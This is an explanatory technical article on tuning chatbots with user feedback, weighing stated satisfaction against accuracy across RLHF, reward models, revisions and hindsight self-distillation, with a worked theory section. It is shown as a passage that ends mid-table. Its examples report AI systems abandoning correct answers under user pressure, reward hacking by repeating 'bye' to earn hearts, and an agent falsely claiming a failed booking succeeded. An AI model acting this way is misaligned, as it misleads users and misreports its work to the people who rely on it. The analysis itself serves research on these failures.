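# Tuning AI systems on conversational user feedback: stated satisfaction and accuracy

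## What it means to tune a policy on user feedback

Developers can keep adjusting a conversational AI system after release, using what users say to it, such as praise, complaints, corrections and repeated questions. Researchers disagree about how much this improves the answers rather than just making users like them more.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, and it correctly answers Canberra. The user replies, "I don't think that's correct. The answer should be Sydney." The chatbot apologises and changes its answer to Sydney, the user says thanks, and the conversation ends. The user's objection follows a template from *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which uses such objections to pressure models to change their answers.

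What a system learns from the exchange depends on how the developer turns the words into training data. If the complaint counts as a mark against the first answer, training makes "Canberra" less likely. If it counts as a correction, "Sydney" becomes the target. If the user's closing thanks count too, the system may learn more broadly that users like it to give way to objections. The developer could look up the answer and discard the exchange, but then the training would depend on the atlas rather than the user's feedback. The developer can't simply discard every objection either. If the chatbot had said Sydney and the user had insisted on Canberra, nearly the same sentence would have been an accurate correction, so the wording of an objection doesn't show whether it is right. *Don't Blame The Preferences* calls it regressive sycophancy when a right answer flips to a wrong one, and progressive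 sycophancy when a wrong answer flips to a right one.

### Policies, rewards and the KL penalty

A policy is the learned rule by which a system chooses its next action or, in a language model, its next word. A language model's policy assigns a probability to every possible continuation of the text. After the question about Australia, for example, it might give Canberra 99% and Sydney 1%. The policy's parameters are the numbers that determine how these probabilities are calculated, and large models have many billions of them. When the chatbot in the example gave in to the user, its parameters did not change, so the next person to ask would still have got Canberra. Tuning changes the parameters, so one user's words can change the answers everyone else gets.

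Training adjusts the policy to increase a number called the reward. In a board game, the rules determine the reward. Conversation has no such rules, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rating a response would get, and use that prediction as the reward.

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions and have it write two answers to the same prompt. A person marks the better one. From many such pairs, a reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. Then the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative, and both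 may be wrong.

The reward model is also an imperfect copy of people's judgement, and a policy that chases its score hard enough will find the places where the copy is bad. So the quantity that training maximises usually includes a charge for moving away from the starting policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives it in this form, averaged over prompts x and answers y:

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

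Here r is the reward model's score, π is the policy in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy it started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities under π are from those under π_ref, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. Programs often estimate the penalty word by word, as β times the difference between the logarithms of the new and old probabilities. If tuning has taken "Sydney" from 1% to 50%, the difference is log 50, about 3.9, and with β at 0.1, writing the word lowers the policy's reward by about 0.39 points.

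The reward would be the same if Sydney were the right answer. The KL penalty discourages every departure from the starting policy, good or bad, so it protects accuracy only to the extent that the starting policy was accurate. Some recent training recipes leave the penalty out, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes.

### Annotators and users

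In ordinary RLHF, paid annotators rate the responses. As Lambert describes it, a developer signs a contract with a data vendor, and the two agree on long instructions that cover corner cases and priorities. The ratings arrive in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, with more of the early batches discarded. The instructions can tell annotators to look up a claim before rating it, and the vendor pays for that time. Annotators also mostly have no stake in the answer, because they don't need it for anything themselves.

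Users get no instructions on how to rate answers. They choose whether to rate, they judge only what they can see, and they often have a stake in the answer. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about how they respond to chatbots. One described checking the output as "more of a gut check", and another admitted to pasting it in unexamined when time was short. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give several reasons why users misjudge: they like to have their views confirmed, they rate an answer before its bad consequences appear, and they can't see much of what a modern system does, such as its calls to other software.

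People who collect preference data ask whether the person who wrote a prompt should also rate the answers, since this arrangement invites flattery. Lambert traces the question to the researcher John Schulman. A developer who hires annotators can give the two jobs to different people, but with user feedback the rater has nearly always written the prompt.

Annotators and users both supply a mix of accurate information and noise. Annotators, like users, favor agreement and long answers, and Lambert counts sycophancy among the biases that enter paid data because nobody thinks to write instructions against it. Users also know what they were trying to do and whether the answer worked when they tried it, which an annotator cannot know. This is much of the case that Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) make in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, based on their work at Meta tuning a chatbot on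 its users' reactions. Annotators follow priorities that researchers wrote down, and those may not be the priorities of the people who use the product.

### Kinds of feedback

User feedback is anything a user of a released system says or clicks that bears on how well the system did. Some feedback is evaluative, such as a thumbs-up or "that's wrong", and indicates how good the response was. Corrective feedback indicates what should have been different. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind "directive" and gives the example "you should have checked the file first". Feedback can also fall between the two. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) wrote their test feedback at three levels: that the answer is wrong, what the problem is, and how to fix it.

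Specific feedback helps more than a bare verdict when the user is right, but does more damage when the user is wrong. "That's wrong" would only have pushed the chatbot away from Canberra, while "The answer should be Sydney" would have taught it a particular falsehood. Corrections are also scarcer than verdicts. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, every turn that the system scores yields an evaluation, but a reply like "thanks, looks good" contains no correction.

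Feedback can also be explicit, like a rating or a complaint, or implicit, meaning that someone has to infer it from what the user does next. The people whom Sharma and colleagues interviewed seldom explained what was wrong. They commonly began by rephrasing the request, "out of sheer laziness" as one of them put it. If that failed they started a new conversation, tried a different chatbot, or took the flawed answer and repaired it themselves. That last habit is awkward for anyone reading the logs, because a user who settles for a poor answer and leaves looks much like one who got what they came for. (Authors draw the line in different places. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, treat a typed request such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as implicit, since the complaint is only implied.)

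Even explicit feedback needs interpreting. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained a small model to interpret users' reactions. The model's first version treated "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise, with confidence above 0.9. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of satisfaction in software developers' prompts, needed a "Cannot Judge" label for cases such as a user pasting in a new error message without comment.

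### Satisfaction and accuracy

Stated satisfaction is how good users say or signal a response was. Accuracy is whether the response is correct or the task got done, judged by something other than the user's impression, such as a test suite, a database, or a reference answer. How closely the two correlate depends a good deal on what the user can see.

Stated satisfaction and accuracy agree when code visibly fails. If a programmer runs the assistant's suggestion, gets an error and complains, the complaint is about a real fault. *Reading Between the Lines* counts a new error caused by the assistant's last suggestion as a sign of dissatisfaction. But users may not notice a fault that produces no error. One example that Don-Yehiya and colleagues give from their test data is a database command for deleting inactive accounts that omits the condition "inactive". The command is still valid, so a user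 who sees it finish without an error might thank the assistant, even though it would delete every account.

For tone and format, user satisfaction is itself the goal. If someone wants shorter paragraphs or a less chirpy manner, their preference settles the matter, but only for them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues mention a person who asked for a pasta recipe and later said that it should be vegan. That correction is valid, but it is no reason to give everyone a vegan recipe. They had a language model sort real complaints and corrections by whether they applied to all users asking the same question, and the model classified 47.9% as doing so. A human checker agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its classifications.

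Users' satisfaction stops tracking accuracy when they cannot check the facts. In one simulation that Williams and colleagues built, a chatbot tries to book a ticket and the booking tool returns an error that the user never sees. Admitting the error tends to bring a bad rating, while claiming that the booking went through brings a good one, at least until the user finds out on the day of travel that there is no ticket. Real users' ratings have the same weakness. Han and colleagues examined messages from Meta's chatbot that had received a heart emoji and found that some were factual answers that users "perceived as correct". The reward model they trained on the hearts was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones.

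Kongsilp measures the problem in a customer-service simulation where the customer sees the conversation but not the database behind it. A model interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected as successes to learn from were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Kongsilp writes that "a reaction carries no information the user did not have."

The Canberra example is slightly different, and perhaps more common, because the user could have checked in ten seconds but didn't. Accuracy is therefore at risk on any fact that users don't check in practice, and there are many more of these than facts they can't check.

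### Sycophancy and reward hacking

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. It includes more than flattery. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update that the company withdrew in April 2025 was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

A model that agrees with a user is not necessarily being sycophantic. If a user believes that 18 − 12 is 6 and the model gives the same answer, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) rightly classes this as genuine agreement. To show that a model has deferred, an experimenter can start with questions it answers correctly on its own and see whether it abandons the answer once a user asserts something false. Even then, seeking the user's approval may not be the only cause. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) points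 out that if a false claim from another source also changes the model's answer, at least part of the effect is a general tendency to go along with whatever is in its context.

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Han and colleagues found a clear example. Meta's users tended to leave hearts as they signed off, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version of the chatbot tuned most strongly on hearts used the word in 2.8% of its responses, up from 0.72%, and sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were not leaving.

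Sycophancy and reward hacking overlap. Saying goodbye too often can be reward hacking, but it is not sycophancy. Answering "Sydney" to earn the user's thanks is sycophancy, and it is also reward hacking if the developer meant the reward to track good answers. If the developer only wanted more thanks, the wrong answer is still sycophantic but is not reward hacking, because the policy did what the developer intended.

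### Why developers want the signal

Paid ratings are expensive. Lambert's example of a small contract is about $500,000. User feedback costs the provider nothing to produce. Williams and colleagues add that it fits the provider's commercial interest, because satisfied users come back, and that it could let a system adapt to each person. OpenAI already uses such feedback, and its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down among the signals that shape its models' behaviour.

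Feedback is rare in any one conversation but plentiful in total. Sharma and colleagues cite a dataset in which 38,992 of about 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, just under 4%, contained feedback. Hearts are rarer still, appearing on roughly 0.1% of the Meta chatbot's messages, but Han and colleagues still had a hundred thousand conversations with hearts to train on. The low rates may partly reflect how researchers count feedback. Liu and colleagues went through 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' later turns, whereas the automatic classifier they tried on the same conversations caught only about 36% of it.

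The feedback also comes from real use. Users ask questions that no annotation guideline covers, and they learn things by acting on the answers.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Dialogue managers, robots and network controllers allow the cleanest measurements, because researchers can record the outcome of the task alongside what users said about it. But their policies are small and their tasks narrow, so the results apply only loosely to chatbots. Training experiments on language models are more comparable. In these experiments, the researcher sets the feedback, knows the right answers and can show cause and effect, but the user is often simulated by a second language model, which may be easier or harder to please than a person.

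Recorded conversations involve real people, but they include no variation in the training, and for most questions nobody recorded the correct answer. Companies can vary the training through A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users different versions of a product, at a scale that no university can match, but these tests mostly measure reactions. Experiments on human raters isolate which features of an answer people reward, but don't show what a policy would learn from those rewards. Where developers publish a model's parameters at successive stages of training, researchers can see at which stage sycophancy grows, although the ratings used in those stages usually come from annotators or other models, not from users. Tests of safeguards provide evidence on whether a developer can keep what users know about errors while filtering out their preference for agreement.

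## How a user's words become a parameter update

To train on the Canberra exchange, a developer splits it into triples. Each triple consists of the conversation before the chatbot's answer (x), the answer (y), and the user's next message (o). The exchange yields two triples. In the first, y is "Canberra" and o is the objection. In the second, x includes the objection, y is the apology containing "Sydney", and o is the thanks. An answer that gets no reply yields no triple, so a user who reads a bad answer and leaves usually has no effect on the training.

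Training then makes some pieces of text more likely and others less. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and for each token the basic step is

change in parameters ∝ A_i · ∇ log π(y_i | x, y_<i)

where y_i is the i-th token of the answer and y_<i stands for the tokens before it. The gradient, ∇ log π, is the direction in which to move all the parameters to make that token more likely. A_i, the advantage, sets how far to move, and a negative advantage reverses the direction. Much of the difference between methods lies in how they get from o to A_i, and each of them throws away a different part of what the user wrote.

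### A vote on the whole answer

The crudest method reduces the user's reply to a single number. In OpenClaw-RL, Wang and colleagues' system for training assistants while people use them, a second language model acts as a judge. It receives the answer and the user's next message, then votes +1, 0 or −1. A developer can collect several votes and take the majority. Under the judge's instructions, thanks or simply moving on counts as +1. A request to redo the task, a correction or a rephrased request counts as −1, and the instructions include the line "A change request IS negative feedback". An ambiguous message gets 0, and training ignores that vote.

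GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the underlying algorithm, normally has the policy answer each prompt several times and calculates each answer's advantage by comparing it with the group's average. A live user sees only one answer, so there is no group to compare it with, and Wang and colleagues instead use the vote, +1 or −1, as the advantage for every token in the answer. If someone complains about one wrong date in a long and otherwise good essay, the whole essay becomes less likely.

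In the Canberra exchange, a judge that followed these instructions would give −1 to "Canberra" and then, when the user said thanks, +1 to "Sydney". The instructions don't require it to check whether the user is right, and the prompt template doesn't include the original question. A judge that could correctly identify the capital of Australia might score the answers differently, but the design doesn't rely on that.

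The training step receives only the sign of the user's message, so the name "Sydney" in the objection never reaches it. This may give little protection against learning a particular falsehood, because probabilities add up to one. If the policy gives Canberra 99% and Sydney 1%, whatever Canberra loses has to go mostly to Sydney.

A developer could also ignore the negative votes. Li, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop*, compared two older rules on a question-answering bot at Facebook. Under reward-based imitation, the bot copies the answers that earned a reward and disregards the rest. Under REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, the advantage is the reward minus the bot's predicted reward, so an answer that earns less than predicted becomes less likely. Imitation would make the false objection to Canberra harmless, but the user's thanks would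 still train the bot to answer Sydney.

### A reward model trained on many reactions

A reward model pools the reactions of many people. The developer labels each o as positive, negative or neutral, then trains the reward model to predict the label from x and y alone. The model can't use o because it will later score answers that no user has seen, including answers to prompts that never received feedback. Meta's model for predicting heart emojis is an example.

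Labelling user feedback takes some care. For *WildReward* (2026), a language model sorted 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 82% were neutral and 17% negative, which leaves around 1% for praise. Some of the complaints were unjustified. For example, users repeatedly objected when the chatbot correctly refused a sensitive request.

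Pooling feedback preserves the average reaction but not the individual messages, which helps when errors are scattered. If one user in a hundred insists on Sydney as Australia's capital and the rest accept Canberra, the reward model will still rate Canberra highly. But its ranking of the two answers depends on how many complaints each attracts. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 20 of every 1,000 users object to Canberra and only 10 object to Sydney, because few know it is wrong. A reward model that predicted these reactions perfectly would rate Sydney higher.

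Averaging can't remove an error that users share, such as a preference for agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how a reward model trained on comparisons can learn the rule "agreement is good", which the policy then exploits on questions very different from those it was learned from.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant that takes account of who is speaking. A language model summarised each user's past conversations as a short "persona", for example someone who likes numbers and concrete evidence. The policy wrote 64 answers to a request, a ready-made reward model scored them with the persona in view, and training taught the policy to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. The user's words therefore shape the persona, while the reward model determines how well each answer suits it. A practical advantage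 is that the method also works on requests where the user never replied to the answer.

### Learning from a revised answer

Votes and averages discard the content of a correction. To keep it, a developer can ask the model to revise its answer in the light of o and then train on the revision. Jin and colleagues did this with messages in which the user tried again and gave some feedback, such as "Could you provide more details?". By their count these made up 26.5% of all user messages in WildChat. Each one produced a pair, the rewrite y⁺ and the original y⁻, and they trained the policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO works on the margin

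m = β [ log π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x) ]

which measures how much more the policy has come to favour the rewrite than the frozen starting copy π_ref did. (Their version adds the persona to x.) The loss is −log σ(m), where σ is the logistic function. The strength of each push is σ(−m), so it begins at 0.5 and fades to about 0.05 once the margin reaches 3. A pair that the policy has already learned hardly moves it.

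A simpler option is to train the model on the revised answer and discard the original. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback for Personalized Question Answering* (Salemi and Zamani, 2026) uses a feedback model to criticise each answer, has the policy revise it, and then fine-tunes the policy to produce the revised answer directly from the question. The resulting policy scored 6.0% higher than one trained by reinforcement learning with a single-number reward. However, the feedback model had read the user's profile and a description of what the user wanted. It was also trained on whichever criticism led to the best-scoring revision, and feedback from live users has no such score.

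The revision reflects what the user asked for, as the model understood it, but it can also contain changes the user didn't request. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* that models tend to over-edit. When asked to fix one fact, a model may also reorganise the answer or change its style, and training then treats the new style as part of what the user wanted.

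If the user is wrong, a compliant revision contains the user's error, and a training pair that prefers "Sydney" to "Canberra" as the capital of Australia teaches the model a falsehood. Whether the model learns the error depends on how revisions are filtered or weighted before training. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that their reward model scored below the original, along with pairs of low overall quality, and most of their gains vanished when they left the filtering out. This filter would catch the Sydney rewrite only if the reward model scored it below the Canberra answer, so the accuracy comes from the reward model and not from the user. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) also trains the model to produce its post-feedback answer on the first attempt, and in one form weights each revised answer by a reward for solving the original problem.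 That works well where such a reward exists, as in mathematics.

In a separate experiment, Jin and colleagues simulated users who pointed to a faulty step in a mathematical solution, with comments like "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", but never supplied the fix. Training on the revised solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The complaints were sure to be true because human annotators had already marked the solutions as wrong. The experiment shows that a true complaint can be useful even when it is vague.

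### Predicting the user's reply

Another approach, forward prediction, uses every word of the user's reply by training the model to predict it. Li, Miller and colleagues tested this on questions about films. When their bot was asked who acted in *Licence to Kill* and answered "Billy Madison," a simulated teacher replied "No, the answer is Timothy Dalton." To predict that reply, the bot has to learn who acted in the film.

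It is less obvious why a better prediction should lead to a better answer. In their network the two share a component. To answer a question, the bot gives each candidate answer a probability and picks the highest. To predict the reply, it mixes all the candidates together in proportion to those same probabilities and attaches a marker to the answer it actually gave. The mixture is

Σ p_c · v_c + p_a · β

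where v_c is the vector for candidate c, a is the answer given and β here is the marker, which is itself learned. The marker enters with strength p_a, the bot's own probability for its answer. If teachers say "Yes, that's right!" after good answers, the bot can only predict the yes by giving good answers a high p_a, and p_a is also what it answers with.

The method needs varied replies, because a bot that always gives its top-ranked answer gets only one kind, and training can collapse into predicting the same reply every time. Li, Miller and colleagues therefore had the bot answer at random some of the time and balanced the training data across types of reply.

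Modern language models have no built-in link between predicting and answering except that the same parameters do both, so training a model to predict doesn't necessarily improve its answers. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on simulated customer-service tasks. Training it only to predict the responses to its actions lowered its success rate from 27.2% to 20.1%. Self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own judgement after seeing the response, reached 29.4% by itself and 38.7% when combined with prediction training. The feedback in these experiments came from tools and programs, so it didn't include the flattery or mistaken facts that users' feedback can contain.

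An advantage of forward prediction on human feedback is that, in principle, a model could learn that people sometimes say Sydney when it tells them Canberra, without changing its own answer about Australia's capital. The 2016 network can't separate the two, because a teacher who rejected Canberra would lower p_a. A large language model might be able to, but then predicting the feedback wouldn't improve its answers either, because although training uses all the words of the message, nothing marks them as a reason to answer differently.

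### Rescoring the answer in hindsight

Self-distillation gets that direction from the model itself. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a chatbot can often fix its answer after reading the user's complaint. The method therefore adds the complaint to the prompt and checks how likely the model would then have been to give its original answer. The model given both the original question x and the user's next message o is called the hindsight policy, π(· | x, o). In practice, a note added after the question introduces o as a future user message and instructs the model to "Use this to guide your answer to the user prompt".

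The model doesn't write a new answer. It goes back over the old one and computes a second probability for each token. The advantage of a token is the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and demands a YES or a NO. The model replies "YES, water is wet." and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model originally gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.40, but gives it 0.10 when the complaint is included in its context. The advantage is log(0.10/0.40), or −1.39, so training makes the comma, and therefore the rest of the sentence, less likely. The probability of "YES" might rise from 0.90 to 0.92, an advantage of +0.02, so training would barely change it. A judge's vote of −1 would have discouraged the "YES" as well.

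The same update has a second description, as a loss to minimise:

L(θ) = Σ_i KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<i) ‖ π̄_θ(· | x, o, y_<i) )

θ is the model's parameters, and the bar means that training treats the hindsight policy as a fixed target during the step. KL is the same divergence as in the KL penalty, but here it pulls the policy towards what the model would have said if it had known the user's reaction. The gradient of this loss averages the advantages over all the tokens the policy might have written at each position. Kleine Buening and colleagues use only the token the policy did write, which takes less compute and gives the same gradient on average.

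The whole algorithm is short:

1. Take the conversation so far, x, and have the policy write an answer y. Record the log-probability of each token.
2. Wait for the user's next message o. If there isn't one, there is nothing to learn.
3. Add o to the prompt and compute the log-probability of each token of y again.
4. Subtract the first set from the second to get the advantages, and take a gradient step.
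5. Repeat with the updated policy.

For recorded conversations, the method skips the first step and rescores answers that another model wrote. This biases the estimate, because the policy might never have written those answers, but it made it possible to train on about 50,000 triples from WildChat, which improved results on most of the benchmarks tested. Under idealised assumptions, the procedure can be interpreted as maximising a reward that exists only in the user's mind.

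Self-distillation can't learn from the parts of the feedback that the model fails to interpret. When the model interprets the feedback correctly, the advantages look sensible. After a request to rewrite an email in a formal tone, the words "Quick", "Hey" and "Just" got strongly negative advantages. After an unrelated question, "What is 27*4?", the advantages were all close to zero, so a change of subject did little harm. But *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a setting in which raw feedback made a model worse, and attributes this to the lack of explicit help in interpreting it. Adding information to the feedback doesn't always help. When Guo and colleagues added the correct outcome and a success or failure label, the success rate of plain self-distillation fell from 30.4% to 22.5%.

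Distilling a whole message can also turn one person's preference, like the wish for a vegan recipe, into everyone's default. To avoid this, Li, Pan and colleagues split each message into parts before distilling. They call a part a Fix if every valid answer to the original task would have to satisfy it, a Spec if only some valid answers would, and a Null if it gives no reliable direction. The main model learns only from the Fixes. A second component uses the Specs to learn when an optional refinement is worth adding, and positive training excludes the Nulls. One of their models classified only 19.4% of the parts in real conversations as Fixes, with 42.9% as Specs and 37.7% as Nulls. If that is about right, distilling whole messages mostly teaches the policy things it shouldn't apply to everyone.

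### Votes and hints together

Wang and colleagues combine self-distillation with the judge's votes. Besides voting, the judge decides whether the user's message contains a useful correction, and if so writes a hint of one to three sentences. The hint takes the place of o in the rescoring. Each token then has two losses, which they add:

L_i = w_RL · L_i^GRPO + w_OPD · L_i^OPD

The first term comes from the vote and the second from the hint (OPD stands for on-policy distillation). Both weights are 1 by default. Hints are rarer than votes but provide more information about each token. When there is no hint, the second term is zero.

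A written hint makes the interpretation of the user's words explicit, which raw self-distillation does not. But it also means the policy learns from another model's interpretation. If a user writes "I don't think that's correct", the hedge may well be lost, because the judge is told to write a "concrete and actionable" hint. Hints can also be incorrect or vacuous, as were roughly a third of those the model wrote for itself in a related method, *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026).

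A bad hint can destabilise training by making the model favour tokens that the policy would almost never write without it. The ratios between the probabilities with and without the hint then become very large, and a few tokens dominate the update. Wang and colleagues therefore have the judge write three hints. For each hint, they compare the policy's four most probable tokens at each position with and without the hint, and count how many appear on both lists. They keep the hint with the highest total. A precise hint tends to reorder tokens that were already probable, whereas a vague or irrelevant one introduces tokens that were not.

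They also clip the update. For each token v among the policy's top four, the advantage is

A_v = w_v · clip( log π_hint(v) − log π_old(v), −C, +C )

where π_hint is the policy with the hint in its prompt, π_old is the policy that wrote the answer, and w_v is the token's share of the probability among the four. The limit C was 1 for personal assistants and 2 in their other experiments. A further clip, standard in this family of algorithms, removes the incentive to change any token's probability by much more than a fifth or so in one round of updates. Without the limit C, in an experiment with a tool-using model, answers kept growing until half of them hit the maximum length. With it, a fifth did.

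In the main test, language models played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, each with an unstated stylistic preference. The student, for instance, disliked bold text and numbered lists. The combined method needed an average of 10.3 sessions before the assistant reliably met the preference from its first reply, compared with 14.1 for votes alone and 29.7 for hints alone. In a repeat of the test with a larger model, choosing hints at random raised the number of sessions from 12.5 to 16.1.

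These results measure how quickly the assistant learned a style. They don't count whether its answers were correct, although the tasks came from a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. Simulated users also give better feedback than real users. Li, Pan and colleagues had a language model grade whether the first feedback on each training task was relevant, identified the problem, was specific and could be acted on. Feedback met all four criteria on 97.0% of tasks with simulated users and 50.4% with real users.

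### When the user's correction is false

The arithmetic that removed the unwanted comma can also remove a right answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the policy gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95, which drops to 0.40 when the user's objection is in the prompt. The advantage is log(0.40/0.95), about −0.87, so training makes Canberra less likely even for users who don't object to it. If the probability drops only to 0.94, the advantage is about −0.01 and the objection has almost no effect. The formula suggests that when a model defers to a mistaken user in conversation, training can write the user's error into the model's parameters.

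The danger depends on how readily the hindsight policy shifts toward the user's objection, and there are reasons to think it shifts more readily than the chatbot does in conversation. Its prompt tells it to use the user's message as a guide, and it can't reason about the objection first because it only rescores tokens that are already written. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that the length of the reply matters a great deal. When models must answer a challenge immediately, abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones seem to reflect a single tendency to switch. When they have room to reason first, self-correction predominates. An answer that gave its reasons first might be safer, because the model would already have processed the case for "Canberra" when it rescored that word.

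How much harm would one false correction do? Probably little, if the model was confident. Before a model turns its preferences into probabilities it gives every token a raw score, and one step changes the score of the written token in proportion to A(1 − p), where p is its current probability. For the comma that is −1.39 × 0.60, or −0.83. For Canberra it is −0.87 × 0.05, or −0.04, about a twentieth as much. (Real training averages over batches and rescales its steps, so the comparison is only rough.)

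Repeated corrections are more worrying, because praise can't easily undo them. A probability can't rise above 1, so a token's advantage can't exceed log(1/p), which is about +0.05 for Canberra at 0.95. A single objection at −0.87 therefore outweighs about seventeen of the strongest possible confirmations. If more than one in eighteen of the users who read "Canberra" objected, its probability would start to fall even if all the others confirmed it as strongly as possible. On the rare occasions when the policy outputs "Sydney", though, users who know better will object, and their objections will have a large effect because the policy gave that answer a low probability. The overall result depends on how many users hold the misconception and how many bother to correct it.

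The techniques that stabilise OpenClaw-RL wouldn't help much. A hint that the capital is Sydney could leave the same four cities at the top of the list in a different order, and the overlap count ignores order. The limit of 1 would reduce the justified correction of the comma from −1.39 to −1 but leave the false correction at −0.87. The judge's vote would probably make Canberra even less likely. Sorting messages as Li, Pan and colleagues do is more promising, because no valid answer to the question could name Sydney, so the objection should count as Null. But the same model does the sorting, so this protects only the facts that it knows and doesn't abandon when a user objects.

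No published experiment appears to have tested the inference directly, by using false corrections in self-distillation and then asking the model the same questions again. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' experiments on adapting to individual users, the simulated users cared about style, and the instructions to the model that compared the answers included "Do NOT judge factual correctness." When they trained a model on recorded chats, its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, was essentially unchanged, which suggests that ordinary conversations don't contain enough false corrections to do visible damage. They warn that the method can't distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones, and suggest that principles in the hindsight prompt might help.

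The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of training. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) show in *LLM Hypnosis* that preference tuning on users' votes alone can plant false facts in a model. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses a training set of arithmetic problems in which the user proposes a correct answer and the model confirms it. Models trained on these accurate examples pick up the habit of agreeing and go on to confirm incorrect answers too.

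Training sycophancy out of a model before applying self-distillation may make self-distillation less effective. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, removing a tiny set of weights that support sycophancy also made models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources, and self-distillation depends on that responsiveness. A similar tradeoff appears when a system stores what users say in a memory and leaves its parameters unchanged. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), correct information in memory led models to fix 38–43% of their wrong answers on science questions, but the same mechanism led them to adopt users' false beliefs.

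If false corrections got into the parameters, the usual tests for sycophancy could miss them, because those tests use only questions that the model answers correctly on its own. A model that had learned from its users that Sydney is the capital of Australia would give that answer even without pressure, so the test would exclude the question.

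## Theory: when raising satisfaction lowers accuracy

False corrections are only one way that user feedback can make a policy less accurate. A simple model of training with a KL penalty gives a general condition for this loss of accuracy, regardless of how the developer turned the users' words into a reward.

Let r(x, y) be the stated satisfaction with answer y to prompt x. Assume that the reward model predicts it perfectly, so that any loss of accuracy comes from what users like and not from errors in predicting it. As before, training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy, here called π_0. Write λ for 1/β, so that a larger λ means stronger tuning. The best possible policy is then

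π_λ(y | x) = π_0(y | x) · exp(λ r(x, y)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, rearrange the objective into β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_λ). The policy in training, π, appears only in the last term, and that term is zero when π equals π_λ.

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with how much users like the answer. At λ = 0 nothing changes, and the β of 0.1 in the earlier Sydney calculation corresponds to λ = 10. If developers leave out the penalty, λ has no upper limit and only the end of training limits the change. The model is idealised because it assumes that training finds the best policy and treats every prompt separately, whereas in a real system all prompts share the same parameters.

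### The covariance rule

Let a(y) be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and consider a single prompt. Differentiating the formula for π_λ shows how fast each answer's probability changes as tuning gets stronger:

dπ_λ(y)/dλ = π_λ(y) · ( r(y) − E_λ[r] )

E_λ means the average under the current policy, so an answer gains probability exactly when users like it better than the current average answer. Multiplying both sides by a(y) and adding up over all answers gives the rate at which accuracy changes:

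dE_λ[a]/dλ = E_λ[a·r] − E_λ[a]·E_λ[r] = Cov_λ(a, r)

This is the covariance of accuracy and satisfaction under the current policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves the same identity for any bounded property of an answer. Putting r in place of a gives the variance of r, which can't be negative, so in this model stronger tuning never lowers satisfaction. Accuracy can go either way. Because a is either 0 or 1, the covariance also equals

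p(1 − p) · (average r of correct answers − average r of wrong answers)

where p is the current accuracy. Tuning therefore raises accuracy for as long as users like the policy's correct answers better, on average, than its wrong ones.

Suppose a policy can give three answers to a question. The first is wrong and curt, with a user satisfaction of 0.1 and a starting probability of 0.30. The second is correct, with a satisfaction of 0.7 and a starting probability of 0.65. The third is wrong but flattering, with a satisfaction of 1.0 and a starting probability of 0.05.

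| Strength of tuning (λ) | Curt wrong answer | Correct answer | Flattering wrong answer | Mean satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 65% | 5% | 0.54 |
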